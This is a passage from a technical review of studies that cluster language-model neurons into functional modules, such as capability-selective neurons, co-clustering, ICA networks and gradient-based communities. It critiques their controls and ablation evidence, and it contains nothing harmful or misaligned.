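Xiao and colleagues then compared the top 5% of neurons for each pair of capabilities. In a Llama layer of 14,336 neurons, that is 717 per capability, and two random sets of that size would share about 36, an overlap of 0.05. Only the comparison with this chance level is informative. They describe the sets as distinctly different partly because each overlaps with itself far more than with the others, but any set overlaps fully with itself. The pair that stands out above 0.05 is translation and linguistic analysis, which makes sense because translation requires correct grammar.

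Xiao and colleagues also set the top 5% of neurons for each capability to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text of each kind. The damage was generally greatest for the matching capability. The two large exceptions were the knowledge neurons in Llama and the translation neurons in Mistral, whose removal harmed all the other capabilities too. They suspect that these sets include neurons that fire on almost every input. Such frequent firing also makes unrelated neurons look similar in co-activation counts.

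This is better causal evidence than noise, and it shows that many of the selected neurons matter more for some kinds of text than for others. But Xiao and colleagues selected these neurons by label rather than by clustering, which they left to future work.

### Where the studies disagree

Pochinkov and colleagues, whose comparison with an untrained Mistral 7B appeared earlier, complete the set. They also studied an image transformer.

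| | Zhang and colleagues | Pochinkov and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | T5, Switch Transformer | Mistral 7B | Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, chat versions |
| Labels | 576 narrow yes-or-no questions | Kinds of text | Seven broad capabilities |
| Clusters | Built in (Switch), unspecified (T5) | From input weights | None |
| Untrained control | Yes | Yes, one model | No |

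Findings differ for untrained models. Zhang and colleagues found that selective neurons in untrained models overlapped no more than expected by chance. Pochinkov and colleagues found that kinds of text that shared many neurons in trained Mistral also tended to share many in an untrained version.

The labels are the most likely reason. Two senses of one word occur in fairly similar sentences, and the true and false statements in a fact sub-function contain the same sorts of names, so an untrained network has little to distinguish them by. By contrast, different kinds of text use different vocabulary, which is enough to activate different neurons even when the weights are random. In Zhang and colleagues' data, random groups in untrained T5 passed 1.6% of the time for word senses, compared with 0.1% for facts and tasks. This small exception fits the explanation, because sentences about different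 senses of a word do contain somewhat different words.

This casts doubt on the results for the seven capabilities. The three with the highest scores, code, mathematics and translation, look very different from ordinary English. Xiao and colleagues take the scores as a sign that neurons specialised during training, but an untrained Llama might give high scores for the same three. Pochinkov and colleagues saw the effect in an earlier model of the Mistral family, so the control seems essential.

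The studies also give different impressions of how separate functions are. For Zhang and colleagues, facts and tasks shared more neurons than chance, while for Xiao and colleagues, different capabilities had mostly distinct neurons. The models differ in size, training and activation function, so any of these might contribute. But the scoring would produce a difference by itself. In the 576 sub-functions, each question has its own texts, and a neuron can score 1 on a fact and 1 on a task. The seven capabilities compete for the same ranking. If a neuron's 1,000 highest activations are all on coding conversations, its score for coding is 1, and the mathematics conversations can start at rank 1,001 at best. Its score for mathematics is then at most

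$$\int_0^1\frac{x}{1+x}\,dx=1-\ln 2\approx0.31$$

If a neuron responds to both coding and mathematics, texts of both kinds share its top ranks, so it can't get a perfect score for either. The low overlap between the seven sets is therefore partly due to the method. Scoring each capability against ordinary text, instead of against the other six, would show how much of the separation remains.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

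Nobody appears to have repeated Zhang and colleagues' full test, with its activation clusters, labelled functions, random partitions and untrained control, on a current language model. *Unlocking Emergent Modularity* (Qiu et al., 2024) came closest to extending the work. It turned ordinary models, up to Llama-30B, into mixtures of experts before fine-tuning and got better results than normal fine-tuning on both familiar and unfamiliar data. However, a grouping could improve fine-tuning without matching any function a person could name.

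*Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025) trained models so that their clusters would interact as little as possible. On the tasks tested, the resulting clusters were no more specialised than those of ordinary models. Separating the computation into clusters evidently doesn't force each one to take on a recognisable function.

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) report in *EMO* that a model built with experts performs much worse when limited to a subset of them for one domain, such as code or mathematics. By contrast, the functional experts in Switch Transformer slightly outperformed the full set, but Zhang and colleagues restricted only four layers, fine-tuned the model afterwards, and tested it on classification tasks, which demand much less than writing code. Wang and colleagues designed a new kind of model to make subsets of experts usable on their own, which would hardly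 be necessary if standard training already sorted experts by domain.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) suggests why domains are a poor guide. It automatically generated descriptions of hundreds of built-in experts and concluded that they specialise in narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than in fields like biology. If so, processing a biology text requires experts for punctuation, lists, citations and much else, and keeping only a few "biology experts" would break the model. The descriptions need the same checks as any automatic label, and built-in experts may differ from clusters in an ordinary layer. But if ordinary layers are organised similarly, the neurons matching a broad label such as "coding" or "knowledge" will be spread over many clusters, even when each cluster has a clear function.

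## Clusters that span the whole model

Most of the clusters described so far contain neurons from only one layer, partly because comparing neurons across layers takes much more computation. But a function such as translation probably involves neurons in many layers. Two recent lines of work look for groups across a whole language model. One divides neurons and texts into matching blocks, and the other uses a method from brain imaging that lets groups overlap.

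### Dividing neurons and texts together

Yu and colleagues split the activation matrix into $K$ modules. Each module consists of a set of neurons $U_k$, from any layers, and a set of texts $S_k$ on which those neurons should be unusually active. Every neuron and every text belongs to exactly one module. Yu and colleagues accept that a neuron can take part in several functions and treat its module as representing its main function.

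Their appendix describes how they fill the matrix. They average a neuron's absolute activation over the tokens of each text, then standardise these averages across texts. (The printed formula subtracts the standard deviation instead of the mean, presumably a misprint.) An entry $A_{i,j}$ of 1 therefore means that neuron $i$ is one standard deviation more active on text $j$ than on an average text. The objective multiplies two quantities:

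$$\mathcal{L}=\xi\,B,\qquad \xi=\frac{\sum_k\sum_{i\in U_k,\;j\in S_k}A_{i,j}}{\sum_k|U_k||S_k|},\qquad B=\frac{K}{\sum_k\frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}$$

The first, $\xi$, is the mean entry over all neuron–text pairs that share a module. Each neuron's entries average zero, so pairing neurons with texts at random gives a $\xi$ of about 0. The balance score $B$ is the harmonic mean of the modules' sizes, where a module's size is the number of neuron–text pairs it contains.

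The algorithm starts from a rough partition, for example from k-means, and alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the texts where they are. Take each neuron in turn and move it to whichever module gives the highest $\mathcal{L}$.
2. Keep the neurons where they are, and do the same for each text.

The procedure stops when a full round changes nothing. No move can then lower $\mathcal{L}$, but the final partition can depend on the starting point and on the order of the neurons.

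Here is an invented matrix with two texts about code and two in French:

| | Code 1 | Code 2 | French 1 | French 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| Neuron 3 | −0.2 | −1.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Neuron 4 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Suppose neurons 1, 2 and 3 start in the code module and neuron 4 is alone in the French one. The entries inside the modules add up to 2.0 + 1.6 − 1.6 + 2.0 = 4.0 over eight pairs, so $\xi=0.5$. The modules contain six pairs and two pairs, so $B=2/(\tfrac16+\tfrac12)=3$ and $\mathcal{L}=1.5$. Moving neuron 3 to the French module raises the sum to 7.2 and gives the modules four pairs each, so $\xi=0.9$, $B=4$ and $\mathcal{L}=3.6$. The algorithm makes the move because it increases $\mathcal{L}$.

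The balance score can also keep a neuron in the wrong module. If neuron 2's entries added up to −0.5 on the code texts and 0.5 on the French ones, it would belong in the French module. But moving it there would leave the code module with one neuron and lower $\mathcal{L}$ from 2.55 to 2.29, so neuron 2 would stay. In a real model, moving one neuron hardly changes the module sizes, but the pressure toward equal sizes grows as a module gets larger than the others.

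This pressure largely determines the sizes of the modules. Yu and colleagues used 7,000 texts to divide the 530,432 feed-forward neurons of Qwen2.5-7B into ten modules. The maximum balance score, which ten equal modules would reach, is 37.1 million pairs, and theirs scored 35.9 million, or 97% of that. Each module must therefore have roughly 53,000 neurons and 700 texts, though there is no reason to expect every function in a model to use the same number of neurons.

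### How informative the modules are

The texts are instructions to a chatbot, 1,200 for each of the seven capabilities that Xiao and colleagues had used. Yu and colleagues set aside 1,400 of them and tested whether a simple classifier could identify which capability a text involved from only the text's average activation in each module. With ten modules, the classifier receives ten numbers per text.

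Yu and colleagues compared their method with standard clustering algorithms. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B with ten modules. $B$ and $\mathcal{L}$ are in millions, and the classifier is a logistic regression. Mini-batch k-means is a faster version of k-means that updates the cluster centres from small samples.

| Method | Mean entry $\xi$ | Balance $B$ | Objective $\mathcal{L}$ | Accuracy |
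|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.639 | 20.6 | 13.1 | 70.7% |
| Mini-batch k-means | 0.624 | 20.1 | 12.5 | 73.4% |
| Agglomerative | 0.518 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 73.0% |
| Spectral | 0.384 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 61.4% |
| Spectral co-clustering | 0.522 | 32.3 | 16.9 | 64.9% |
| Yu and colleagues | 0.702 | 35.9 | 25.2 | 75.4% |

Their method easily scores highest on $\mathcal{L}$, but it is the only one designed to maximise it, so accuracy is a fairer comparison. With 1,400 test texts, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a two-point lead over mini-batch k-means could be partly luck. However, their method had the highest accuracy in all 24 combinations of three model sizes, four numbers of modules and two classifiers, beating the best baseline by 0.2 to 7.5 points.

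A higher value of the objective $\mathcal{L}$ does not reliably mean more informative modules. Spectral co-clustering has a higher $\mathcal{L}$ than k-means (16.9 versus 13.1), but its accuracy is almost six points lower. Agglomerative clustering has a lower $\mathcal{L}$ than k-means but a higher accuracy. The balance score $\xi$ does not fully explain this mismatch, because agglomerative clustering and co-clustering have nearly the same $\xi$ but differ by eight points in accuracy.

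Like other clustering objectives, $\mathcal{L}$ cannot be used to choose the number of modules, because $B$ shrinks as modules are added and each block contains fewer pairs. For Qwen2.5-7B, $\mathcal{L}$ fell from 64.6 with five modules to 9.0 with 20, while accuracy rose from 60.0% to 81.8%. Accuracy had levelled off by 15 modules, at 82.4%.

Guessing would be right 14% of the time, but random groups of neurons would be a better baseline, and neither the main text nor the appendix includes one. Averages over random groups of 53,000 neurons would differ very little, typically by a few thousandths of a standard deviation, but the differences would be the same every time the model read a given text. Each average is a slightly different mixture of everything the neurons respond to, and a linear classifier could amplify the differences if the averages were rescaled first. Ten random groups might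 therefore do much better than 14%. An untrained model might too, because code and translation requests contain such distinctive words.

Yu and colleagues also show a heatmap of how active each module's neurons are on each module's texts. Its bright diagonal is their visual evidence that the modules are separate, but the algorithm maximises that diagonal. Choosing the best module for each neuron would produce a diagonal even on pure noise of this size, but with a $\xi$ of only about 0.06, compared with the 0.70 they found. The neurons therefore do share preferences for some texts over others, but that could be true of a model with ten distinct modules or of one whose neurons vary continuously.

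The study shows that the modules are informative about what kind of text the model is reading, but it also contains no ablations, so it doesn't test their causal role. A basic test would ablate one module, then a random group with the same number of neurons in each layer, and compare the damage on the module's own texts with the damage on other texts.

### Hierarchy and depth

Yu and colleagues also conclude that the model's functions form a hierarchy. When they divided Qwen2.5-3B into ten modules, one was for algorithmic programming. When they divided it into 20, there were separate modules for analysing and debugging code and for software and system programming. Similarly, modules for creative, formal and professional writing replaced a general writing module.

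Modules with half as many texts will tend to have narrower topics whether or not the model has a hierarchy. In a real hierarchy, the small modules would also nest inside the large ones. The algorithm produces each partition separately, so nesting is not guaranteed. One could test for it by finding, for each of the 20 small modules, the largest share of its neurons that belongs to any one of the ten large modules. This share would be little more than 10% by chance and 100% under perfect nesting. Yu and colleagues do not report the overlap, and rely instead on coloured maps of the neurons and on the modules' names.

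The names given to modules need checking. Yu and colleagues gave a language model the texts that most activated each module, told it that each set was a category, and asked what the texts in each category had in common. They then concluded that every module matched an interpretable function. But in their sample response for five modules, one label describes short, direct queries and another describes text that is mostly not in English. Both labels describe the input's form and could apply to many different tasks.

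Short queries could form a module because each neuron's activations are averaged over the tokens in a text. The first token has 10% of the weight in a ten-token text and 0.2% in a 500-token text, so a neuron that fires strongly at the start of every text would look selective for short ones. Recomputing the matrix without the first few tokens would show whether the module still appears.

Yu and colleagues also infer that simple functions need only the early layers, while reasoning depends on later ones. With Qwen2.5-3B divided into ten modules, neurons in the modules for information retrieval and direct queries were most numerous in layers 1 and 2. Those for algorithmic programming peaked at layer 23, those for role-playing at layer 26, and those for mathematics and physics at layers 15 and 32. Neurons for translation and linguistics were spread fairly evenly across the layers.

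The counts show where neurons respond most strongly to a kind of text, which may not be where the model does most of the computation for that text. A neuron in layer 23 may respond to code only because earlier layers have already identified the text as code. The clustering also assigns every neuron to a module, so a peak for one module in a layer leaves fewer neurons there for the others. Supporting the claim about retrieval would require disabling later layers and showing that the model can still retrieve information.

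One of the modules for languages other than English has many neurons in the early and late layers but few in the middle. Yu and colleagues connect this with an existing hypothesis that models convert other languages into an English-like form, process that, and convert the result back. The pattern fits this hypothesis, but it also fits a simpler account in which early and late neurons are tied to particular words and middle neurons respond to topics in any language. Ablating the early, middle and late parts of the module separately on French questions would be more informative than counting neurons.

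### Independent component analysis

Brain-imaging researchers have long used a method called independent component analysis (ICA) to find networks of regions. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, applied it to GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B. ICA assumes that each recorded signal is a weighted sum of hidden sources that vary independently:

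$$x_i(t)=\sum_{k}A_{ik}\,s_k(t)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is the signal of unit $i$ at token $t$, $s_k(t)$ is the strength of source $k$ at that token, and $A_{ik}$ is how much the source affects the unit. Only the left-hand side is known. ICA can estimate the rest because a sum of independent signals is usually closer to a normal distribution than the signals that went into it. The sources should therefore be the combinations of units that look least normal. The algorithm that Liu and colleagues use, FastICA, works roughly as follows:

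1. Subtract each unit's mean, then transform the signals into a set of uncorrelated ones with a variance of 1.
2. Choose a random weighted combination of these and adjust its weights repeatedly until its distribution is as far from normal as possible. This is the first source.
3. Find more sources in the same way, keeping each uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
4. Undo the transformation to recover the weights $A_{ik}$.
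5. For each source, keep the units whose weights exceed a threshold. These units form a "functional network".

The last step allows networks to overlap. Suppose four units have these weights:

| | Source 1 | Source 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Unit 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Unit 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unit 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the first network is {1, 2} and the second is {2, 3}. Unit 2 belongs to both and unit 4 to neither. A partition would have to assign every unit to exactly one group.

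The "neurons" that Liu and colleagues record are entries in the output of each feed-forward layer, whereas elsewhere in this report the word refers to hidden neurons. GPT-2 has 12 layers with 768 output entries each, which gives the 9,216 "neurons" they analyse, but its feed-forward layers contain 36,864 hidden neurons. Each output entry is a sum that can include contributions from all 3,072 hidden neurons in its layer, so a network of entries doesn't identify a group of hidden neurons.

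To test whether the networks recur, Liu and colleagues extracted ten template networks from 100 texts combined, then ten networks from each of 100 other texts. They repeated this with news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code. They counted two networks as similar if more than 20% of the entries found in either network were found in both. Two networks of 30 entries each would need to share at least 11. They chose this low threshold because networks that passed it looked alike by eye.

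In GPT-2, most templates had dozens of matches in each kind of text, and one had 208 among the encyclopedia articles. In Qwen2.5-3B, two templates recurred often in at least three of the four kinds of text, while most had few or no matches. ChatGLM3-6B had only 19 matches across all templates and texts. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so that ten networks from a short text are too few to match the templates. That may be right, but the result would look the same if larger models had no stable networks of this kind. Decomposing longer texts into more networks could help distinguish these explanations.

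### Masking the networks and keeping them

Unlike Yu and colleagues, Liu and colleagues tested whether their networks affect the model's performance. They fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on several tasks, then masked all the entries in ten networks, which made up less than 2% of the total. As a control, they masked a random 15% of the entries. The table includes CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical), AG News (identifying the topic of a news story) and SQuAD (answering questions about a passage). Scores are accuracies, except for SQuAD, which is scored by overlap with the correct answer.

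| Task | Intact | Random 15% masked | Ten networks masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 77.8 | 73.8 | 57.7 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 91.6 | 90.8 | 54.4 |
| MNLI | 68.5 | 68.8 | 60.0 |
| AG News | 86.1 | 84.9 | 55.6 |
| SQuAD | 34.0 | 31.5 | 13.4 |

Masking the networks did much more damage than masking at least seven times as many random entries, so ICA clearly finds entries that matter, but it is less clear that their grouping into networks matters. If the sources are independent and each has a variance of 1, the variance of unit $i$ is $\sum_k A_{ik}^2$. A unit whose signal varies little therefore has small weights for every source and can't pass the threshold. One whose signal varies a lot may pass it for several sources. The published formulas centre the signals without standardising them, so the networks probably over-represent high-variance entries, and masking those should damage the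 model however they are grouped. The missing control is to mask the same number of entries from the same layers, chosen only for high variance.

When masked one at a time on AG News, six of the ten networks each lowered GPT-2's accuracy by less than 2.5 points. Masking any one of the other four lowered it to between 57.5% and 70.4%. Size doesn't explain the difference. Two of the networks had 15 entries each, but masking one left accuracy at 84.8% while masking the other cut it to 67.5%. Masking the most damaging network, which had 36 entries, cut accuracy to 57.5%, and masking all ten together only cut it to 55.6%. Since networks can overlap, the four damaging ones might share a handful of crucial entries. Masking only the shared entries would test this.

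In the larger models, the damage was too general to reveal any particular function. With ten networks masked, Qwen2.5-3B scored between 0 and 1.7% on all seven tasks. Random guessing would score higher on a yes-or-no question, so the model must have stopped giving usable answers. ChatGLM3-6B scored 14.2% on sentiment and below 5% on everything else. Liu and colleagues report no random mask for Qwen. For ChatGLM, they show that it could still summarise one news article with a random 15% of the model's entries masked. Masking single networks made most of its summaries of that article unreadable or empty, but masking the largest network, which had 4,016 entries, left the summary fairly intact.

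In the reverse experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the networks and masked everything else in the feed-forward outputs. As they extracted more networks, the number of entries kept generally grew and performance recovered. With 512 networks, GPT-2 kept 1,606 entries on AG News, or 17% of the total, and matched its original accuracy. They summarise their results as showing that about 10% of the units are enough, but GPT-2 needed from about 8% to 34%, depending on the task, to come within a point of its original score.

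The study lacks two controls that these results need. One is to keep a random set of entries of the same size, which would show whether the choice of entries matters. The other is to mask every feed-forward output, because attention still works in all these tests and may solve part of the task alone. GPT-2 scored 68.5% on AG News with just 86 entries left, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four topics, but without these controls it is hard to know how much of that score depends on those entries.

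Some scores also overstate the recovery. On CoLA, both Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B scored exactly 69.13% at every setting with 64 or more networks. They were probably calling every sentence grammatical, since about 69% of the test sentences are, and two different models are unlikely to agree so precisely by judging grammar. On AG News, Qwen went from 0.6% with 64 networks to 72.8% with 128, slightly above its original score. Such an abrupt jump suggests that the smaller set lacked something the model needs to produce any answer.

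### Follow-up studies

The same group then applied the method to signals from actual feed-forward neurons in *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025). They recorded the two signals that a gated neuron multiplies together and standardised each one, so that neurons with widely varying signals had no advantage. They split 3,200 texts into groups of 40, extracted 128 networks from each group, and kept every neuron that appeared in at least one network.

 

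With 80 groups of texts, that makes 10,240 networks for a layer of 11,008 neurons in Llama-2-7B. The boundaries between networks then hardly matter, because the method depends only on whether a neuron belongs to at least one of them. Liu and colleagues pruned 20% of Llama-2-7B and of Vicuna-7B, a model fine-tuned from it, and got slightly lower perplexity than with FLAP, the strongest rival method. Vicuna's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 11.3 to 16.4, against 16.7 with FLAP. At 30% pruning, FLAP did better in three of four comparisons. The study has no random-pruning baseline. To save computation, Liu and colleagues worked layer by layer, so their networks don't span the model. They propose networks across layers only as a hypothesis.

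*FNF* uses network activity to check whether one model derives from another. The method extracts 64 networks from each model's block outputs on ten texts, tracks each network's average activity across tokens, and correlates every network in one model with every network in the other. The score is the highest of these 4,096 correlations. Llama-2-7B and its chat version scored 0.95. The chat version scored 0.30 and 0.21 against two models with the same architecture that other developers trained from scratch on different data.

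If the texts alone determined how the networks behave, the separately trained models should have matched well too, so their low scores suggest that much of a network's activity comes from the model's particular training. But a high score needs only one matching pair out of 4,096, so it doesn't show that two models share most of their networks. The study also includes no ablations. *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models* (2024) links groups of artificial neurons to human brain networks by using the groups' activity to predict brain scans. This link is also a correlation, so a group could predict a brain scan well without affecting the language model's own output.

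## Grouping neurons by their joint effect on predictions

The methods so far group neurons by how they respond to text and test the effects of the groups afterwards, if at all. Shilov and colleagues instead estimate how much each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B influences each prediction, then group neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions.

### Activation times gradient

Let $a_i$ be a neuron's activation at the last token of a prompt, and $\hat y$ the next token that the model considers most likely. The neuron's score is

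$$\left|\,a_i\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial a_i}\right|$$

The derivative measures how quickly the log probability of $\hat y$ changes as the activation changes. Multiplying it by the activation gives a linear estimate of the effect of setting the neuron to zero. One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every neuron, whereas ablating the neurons one at a time would take about 459,000 runs per prompt.

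Unlike activation similarity, the score depends on the neuron's output vector. A layer's output is the sum of $a_i v_i$ over its neurons, so the derivative equals $v_i\cdot u$, where $u$ is the gradient of the log probability with respect to that output. In the toy layer from the start of this report, the activations were 2, 0 and 3 and the output vectors $(0,1)$, $(5,5)$ and $(1,0)$. If $u=(0.1,1)$, the scores are:

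| | Activation | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Ranking neurons by activation alone would put neuron 3 first, although its output hardly affects the prediction, and ranking them by gradient alone would put the inactive neuron 2 first. Neuron 1 ranks first only when activation and gradient are multiplied.

A straight-line estimate can be far too low when several neurons support the same word. In the earlier example, where six neurons each add 1 to the right word's score, the word has a probability of 0.98 and the estimate for each neuron is only 0.018. The six estimates add up to 0.11, but removing all six neurons lowers the log probability by 2.1. However, when only two words are plausible, the model's confidence shrinks every neuron's gradient by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. Shilov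 and colleagues use only the ranking, keeping the five neurons with the highest estimates in each layer, however small those estimates are.

Shilov and colleagues checked their score against neurons that other researchers had already identified. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how the same model answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. They found that it adds six and eight to get 14, then converts 14 to February, and they traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shilov and colleagues ranked that layer's neurons by their average score on 256 prompts of each type. The top 40 included 17 of the 28 neurons for plain addition, 20 of the 26 that matter for hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays. Forty neurons chosen at random from the layer's 14,336 would usually include none. The check covers only arithmetic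 in one layer, but it shows that the score can find neurons first identified by a much more laborious method.

### From scores to tested communities

The full method has four steps:

1. Score the neurons in the first 30 layers on about 10.5 million prompts, and keep the top five per layer on each prompt.
2. Count how often each pair of neurons is in the top five on the same prompt, and connect the pairs that coincide much more often than chance predicts, weighted by their z-scores.
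3. Run Leiden at six resolutions and pool the communities. Remove the 17 "always-on" neurons, the very frequent ones mentioned earlier, and discard communities with more than 128 neurons.
4. Test each community on new prompts where at least one of its neurons is in the top five.

Step 4 uses the three tests described earlier and sets the ablated neurons to zero at the last token. The KL divergence must be at least 0.7 for necessity and for layer necessity, and at most 0.2 for sufficiency, all on the same set of layers.

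If the intact model is certain of the next word, a divergence of 0.7 means the word's probability has dropped to about 0.50, and a divergence of 0.2 means it has dropped to about 0.82.

### Six neurons that follow "an"

One community passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7% of these ended in the article *an*. For example, the intact model gives *essential* a probability of 0.75 after "Diagnostic services play an". Ablating the community changes the top prediction to *crucial*, which is ungrammatical after *an*.

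These prompts show that the community rarely matters anywhere except after *an*, but they don't show how often it matters there. To find out, Shilov and colleagues took 8,000 random prompts ending in *an*, whether or not the community had passed on them, and tested its six neurons in layers 2 to 14. Ablating the six neurons gave the median divergence of 4.99 mentioned earlier. It also changed the probability of the intact model's top word by 0.42 on average, which is large given that this probability averaged 0.57 before ablation.

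Keeping the six and four always-on neurons and instead ablating the others in those layers changed the top word's probability by only 0.08, with a median divergence of 0.053. Ablating the six neurons barely changed the predictions for a few prompts. These prompts tended to end in the middle of common expressions, such as "to give you an", where the phrase makes *example* likely.

To see how the six work together, Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the group passes the tests and tried all 64 ways of keeping some of its members. The other neurons in the six layers stayed ablated, apart from the always-on ones. Each member is in a different layer, so the layer number identifies it:

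| Members kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 4.56 |
| 14 | 0.68 |
| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All six | 0.06 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest on its own, but the group works just as well without it. The pair of neurons in layers 5 and 14 is close to sufficient, since it does almost as well as all six. But removing the pair raises the divergence only to 0.65, because the other four can produce most of the effect. Selecting for sufficiency alone would therefore give a group of two and leave out the backups, which belong in the larger group we would get by selecting for necessity.

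Some communities are less redundant. One group of seven neurons, in layers 23 to 27, copies names from earlier in the text. For instance, when a prompt mentions a file called Delta.exe, ablating the group stops the model from repeating *Delta*. Removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised this group's mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The group passes the necessity test, but that neuron would also pass by itself, so we can infer little from the result about what the other six contribute.

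### How many predictions the communities explain

Shilov and colleagues call a prompt explained if at least one community passes all three tests on it. These are the shares of held-out prompts:

| Largest community allowed | Layers explained by one community | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 128 neurons | At least 1 | 10.3% |
| 128 neurons | At least 4 | 8.7% |
| 128 neurons | At least 12 | 3.3% |
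| 16 neurons | At least 1 | 6.7% |
| 16 neurons | At least 8 | 2.5% |

Calling these prompts "explained" is generous, since the community accounts only for what the feed-forward neurons in certain layers contribute at the last token, while attention and all the other layers work as usual. However, 10.3% may understate the method's success, because no community can pass on a prompt where removing whole layers makes no difference. The share of explained prompts among those that pass the layer-necessity test would be a fairer measure.

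Coverage was almost the same on the prompts used for discovery (10.2%), so the communities don't just fit that sample. Coverage is also uneven across communities. At the best single resolution, ten communities cover about 1.5% of all prompts, roughly a quarter of the total coverage at that resolution.

To find out what the communities do, Shilov and colleagues gave a language model up to 100 prompts for each of 5,281 communities, with the predictions before and after ablation. It sorted them into eight classes:

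| What the communities do | Share of explained prompts | Share of communities |
|---|---|---|
| Complete common phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Suppress particular tokens | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Handle formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Handle grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Complete split words | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Promote a topic's vocabulary | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Retrieve or compute | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Other | 2.5% | 5.3% |

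A typical phrase community promotes *each* only where *each other* would fit. A suppression community of two neurons in layer 29 lowers the probability of the word *fractions*; in one prompt, ablating them raised it from 0.21 to 0.74. There are few grammar communities, but each covers many prompts. One has nine neurons in nine layers and controls whether the model predicts *is* or *are* after *there*. A group of 42 neurons in layers 18 to 21 handles multiplication, including factorising 799 into 17 × 47 and converting kilometres to miles.

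Most of these jobs are much narrower than labels such as "coding" or "translation", which earlier studies tried to match to neurons. *The Expert Strikes Back* similarly found that built-in experts specialise in small operations. But the method is biased towards narrow jobs, because it analyses one token at a time and relies on behaviours that recur often.

The labels have an advantage over most automatic descriptions because the language model was given each community's effect on predictions as well as the texts that activate it. They have not been tested on new prompts. The instructions also gave the model rough expected frequencies for two of the finer labels, based on a manual review of 1,378 communities, so the shares are not fully independent of that review. Shilov and colleagues warn that labels may be wrong or too broad.

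Failing to find a community for a behaviour doesn't prove that no small group of neurons produces it. The text may contain too few examples, the score may miss the relevant neurons, or Leiden may split them across communities. Leiden also puts each neuron in only one community at each resolution, although a neuron may have several functions.

Shilov and colleagues score and ablate neurons only at the last token, which may be the most serious limit of their work. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured which neurons contribute most to predictions in the chat version of the same model. In the first layer, the top contributor was at an earlier token more than half the time, so Shilov and colleagues will miss much of what early layers do. They also studied only one model, and no other group appears to have repeated the search on another.

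### Choosing neurons by activation size

Shilov and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the top five neurons, which is the closest their study comes to testing activation similarity. They repeated the search with one million prompts and eight different scores. They then ran the same causal tests on 852,263 prompts and counted how many the first 10,000 communities explained:

| Score used to choose neurons | Prompts explained |
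|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient for the word that actually came next | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the gap between the top two words | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of output vector | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91% |

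Activation size is a poor way to choose neurons for this method. The steps after scoring were the same in every run, so the gap between 2.72% and 9.94% comes from which neurons entered the graph. A neuron can fire strongly without affecting the next word, and five such neurons are enough to fill a layer's places in the graph. Accounting for the output vector's length hardly helps, because a long vector matters only if its direction changes this prediction.

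Activation is still useful, since multiplying the gradient by it raises coverage from 6.31% to 9.94%. This is presumably because the multiplication removes inactive neurons that would matter if they were active, like neuron 2 in the toy layer.

The shuffled communities are a demanding baseline, so their slightly better results don't show that activation-based communities are no better than random. Shilov and colleagues made the baseline by taking the communities that explained at least one prompt in the activation-times-gradient run and swapping neurons between them within each layer. Every shuffled community therefore consists of neurons that the gradient helped to select, and a community can sometimes pass the tests because of a single powerful neuron, even if its other neurons are irrelevant.

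The shuffle is the right comparison for the 9.94%, and it shows that the grouping itself adds about seven percentage points. Judging the grouping in the activation-only runs would require shuffling those communities instead. If coverage then fell from 2.72% to, say, 0.5%, the activation-based groups would contain real structure despite their low score.

The experiment also doesn't test correlation clustering. A Pearson correlation uses a neuron's activation on every token, including small values and zeros. This experiment recorded only whether a neuron was among the top five of 14,336 in its layer, so a neuron that always came sixth would never appear, even if its activations correlated perfectly with another neuron's.

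The causal tests also favor the gradient score because they set neurons to zero at the last token, and the score estimates how that change affects the current prediction. A correlation cluster that prepares information for later tokens could be important and still fail these tests.

Two further experiments would be more informative. One is to build correlation clusters of at most 128 neurons and run the same three tests on them and on shuffled versions. The other is to keep the gradient-selected neurons but group them by activation correlation, which would separate the effect of selecting neurons from the effect of grouping them.

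Clustering by correlation would probably work well for some groups and badly for others. The six *an* neurons all seem to respond to the same article, so their activations may well correlate. The addition neurons are a harder case. Feucht and colleagues found that they split into separate clusters, each tracking the sum with a different period, such as 2, 5 or 10.

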